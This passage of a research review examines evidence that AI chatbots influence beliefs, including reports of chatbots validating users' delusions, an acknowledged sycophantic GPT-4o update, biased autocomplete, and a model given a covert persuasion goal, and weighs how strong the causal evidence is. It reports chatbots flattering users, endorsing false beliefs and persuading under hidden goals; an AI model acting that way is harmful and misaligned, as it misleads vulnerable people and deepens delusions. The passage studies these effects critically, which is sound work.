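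A larger set of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that also supplied some of the chat logs. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) examined 185 reports that the group had collected from affected people and those close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Many reports mentioned isolation, broken relationships or lost jobs, and four described a death by suicide. But the reports came only from people who chose to report harm, nobody verified their accounts, and the clinicians agreed only moderately about which reports described delusions.

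Even accurate reports would leave several explanations open. Chatbots may cause delusions, or people who are becoming deluded may turn to chatbots because others no longer listen to them. Lack of sleep, drugs or isolation might lead to both. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he entered treatment. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only later, so it probably didn't start his psychosis, though it may have helped sustain it. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors also regarded the chatbot as one of several factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the existing evidence can't establish that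 chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

The timing of the harm is weak evidence of its cause. Most of the cases that Morrin and colleagues had dates for began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. That month it also extended the chatbot's memory across conversations, and the number of users was growing. Any of these could explain the cluster. A better test would compare new cases of psychosis among users of GPT-4o and other chatbots, before and after the update.

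Researchers can at least test how chatbots behave in these conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to see how newer models respond, and finds that the models still behave in ways typical of such spirals. Developers can try to fix this behavior even while its effect on users remains uncertain.

### Applying the four checks

The results look different when we ask whether the influence depends on truth, whether people notice it and whether new information corrects it:

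| Influence | Depends on truth? | Do people notice? | Does new information correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased autocomplete | Apparently not much | Mostly not | Learning of the bias made no difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal | Unclear, since the studies didn't compare true claims with false ones | The goal was hidden | Unclear, since the debriefing came after the final ratings |
| Hidden incentives in advice | Unclear, since many of the statements were matters of opinion | The incentive was hidden | Unclear, for the same reason |
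| Biased face classifier | No, people learned from it whether it was accurate or biased | Often not | An accurate AI improved judgements, but in a separate test |
| Flattering agreement | No, confirming examples appear even when the guess is wrong | People seem to take the examples as evidence | Conflicting examples lowered confidence sharply |
| Validated delusions | No, the chatbots endorsed false beliefs | 40.5% of all the reports mentioned loss of insight | Rarely, because resistance to evidence is part of what makes a belief a delusion |

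*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that the entry on truth for autocomplete relies on. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant biased in favour and others with one biased against. Participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph that matched their assistant's bias, and more likely to say they held that view.

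Autocomplete looks most like a bypass of reasoning because people didn't notice its influence and warnings didn't prevent it, but the warnings may have failed because telling someone that an assistant is biased doesn't rebut what it wrote. A person persuaded by its point about the Eighth Amendment still has that point after the warning. A stricter test would give the best replies to the assistant's arguments both to people who had written with it and to people who had only read those arguments in a list. If the people who had written with the assistant still stayed closer to its position, the arguments alone would not explain the difference.

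It is harder to tell whether people would endorse these influences if they understood them. Participants who called the autocomplete suggestions balanced weren't endorsing their effect, because most denied that there was one. People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, but they might have felt differently if they had known that the researchers set it up to take their side. The clearest rejections come from people who told a support group that their own delusions had harmed them. People who are still deluded are much less likely to report this, so we can't infer from these accounts how most affected people would judge what happened to them.
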